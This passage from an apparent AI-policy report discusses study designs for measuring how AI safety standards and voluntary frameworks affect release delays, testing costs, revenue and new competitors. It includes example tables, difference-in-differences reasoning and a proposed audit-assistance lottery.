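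Launches in different regions offer a better comparison. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but did not launch it in the European Union until July, after the Irish data-protection regulator raised questions. The product was the same, so European rules probably caused most of the two-month delay. Voluntary promises usually apply worldwide, so they seldom cause such delays between regions.

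There is little direct evidence of how standards affect smaller AI developers. Research on other rules suggests that the effect depends on what a standard requires. An open specification can help newcomers, as the smart-grid standards seem to have done, while a requirement that is expensive to meet can hurt them. A study of voice-recognition companies under California's privacy law found that those with large stores of their own data gained an advantage. A researcher measuring the effect would have to look for companies that never started, since a survey of existing developers would miss them.

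### A study that could settle more

A better study would begin before the next set of standards takes effect and measure several outcomes, because a rule might delay releases without reducing sales.

| Outcome | What to collect | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Weeks from the end of training to release | Blaming a safety test for a delay with another cause |
| Cost | Extra staff time and computing power for testing | Counting tests the company would have run anyway |
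| Growth | Revenue and number of regular users | Crediting a promise with sales that came from a better model |
| New competitors | Developers releasing their first capable model | Missing those that gave up before releasing anything |

Researchers should also record accidents and other harm, because a standard can be cheap and still fail to prevent them. They should choose the main outcome in advance, because testing several outcomes makes a false alarm more likely. With four unrelated outcomes and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is about 19 per cent.

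The comparison group would be developers that have not yet adopted the standard. But the most careful developers may adopt it first, which makes a simple comparison misleading. Suppose the average time spent on testing changes like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that adopt the standard | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | +2 weeks |
| Developers that do not | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | +2 weeks |

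After the standard is introduced, adopters test for six weeks longer than non-adopters, but the gap was the same before. Both groups added two weeks of testing, so the standard probably made no difference.

Comparing changes does not solve the problem if the companies most exposed to danger sign first. A developer might adopt a standard because its next model looks able to break into computers. It would probably have tested that model for longer anyway, and researchers would wrongly attribute the extra weeks to the standard. They can check whether adopters and non-adopters were already diverging before adoption, but this would not reveal a danger that appeared at the same time as adoption.

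Developers published their first safety frameworks at different times, from Anthropic in September 2023 to Meta in February 2025. Researchers could use these differences to help estimate the frameworks' effect, by comparing companies that had adopted one with companies that had not yet done so. Meta's date is especially useful because the Seoul commitments set the deadline nine months in advance, so Meta is less likely to have been reacting to a sudden danger. Researchers would need to count adoption from when a company changed its practice, which may be months before or after it published anything.

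The small number of frontier developers limits what any such study can show. Even if three of six similar companies adopt a standard and those three have the longest delays, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 possible groups of three. Studying dozens of models does not fully solve this, because models from the same company share its managers and habits.

A public agency could measure cost more clearly by holding a lottery among smaller developers. Suppose 200 apply for free help with an audit, and the agency can afford to help 100. If it chooses them at random, the two groups should be similar in how careful they are and how much danger they are exposed to. The agency could then compare their spending, release dates and survival over the next two years. It could use a lottery for help with paperwork, training or routine security checks, but it should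 not use one to decide which companies must guard against a catastrophe.
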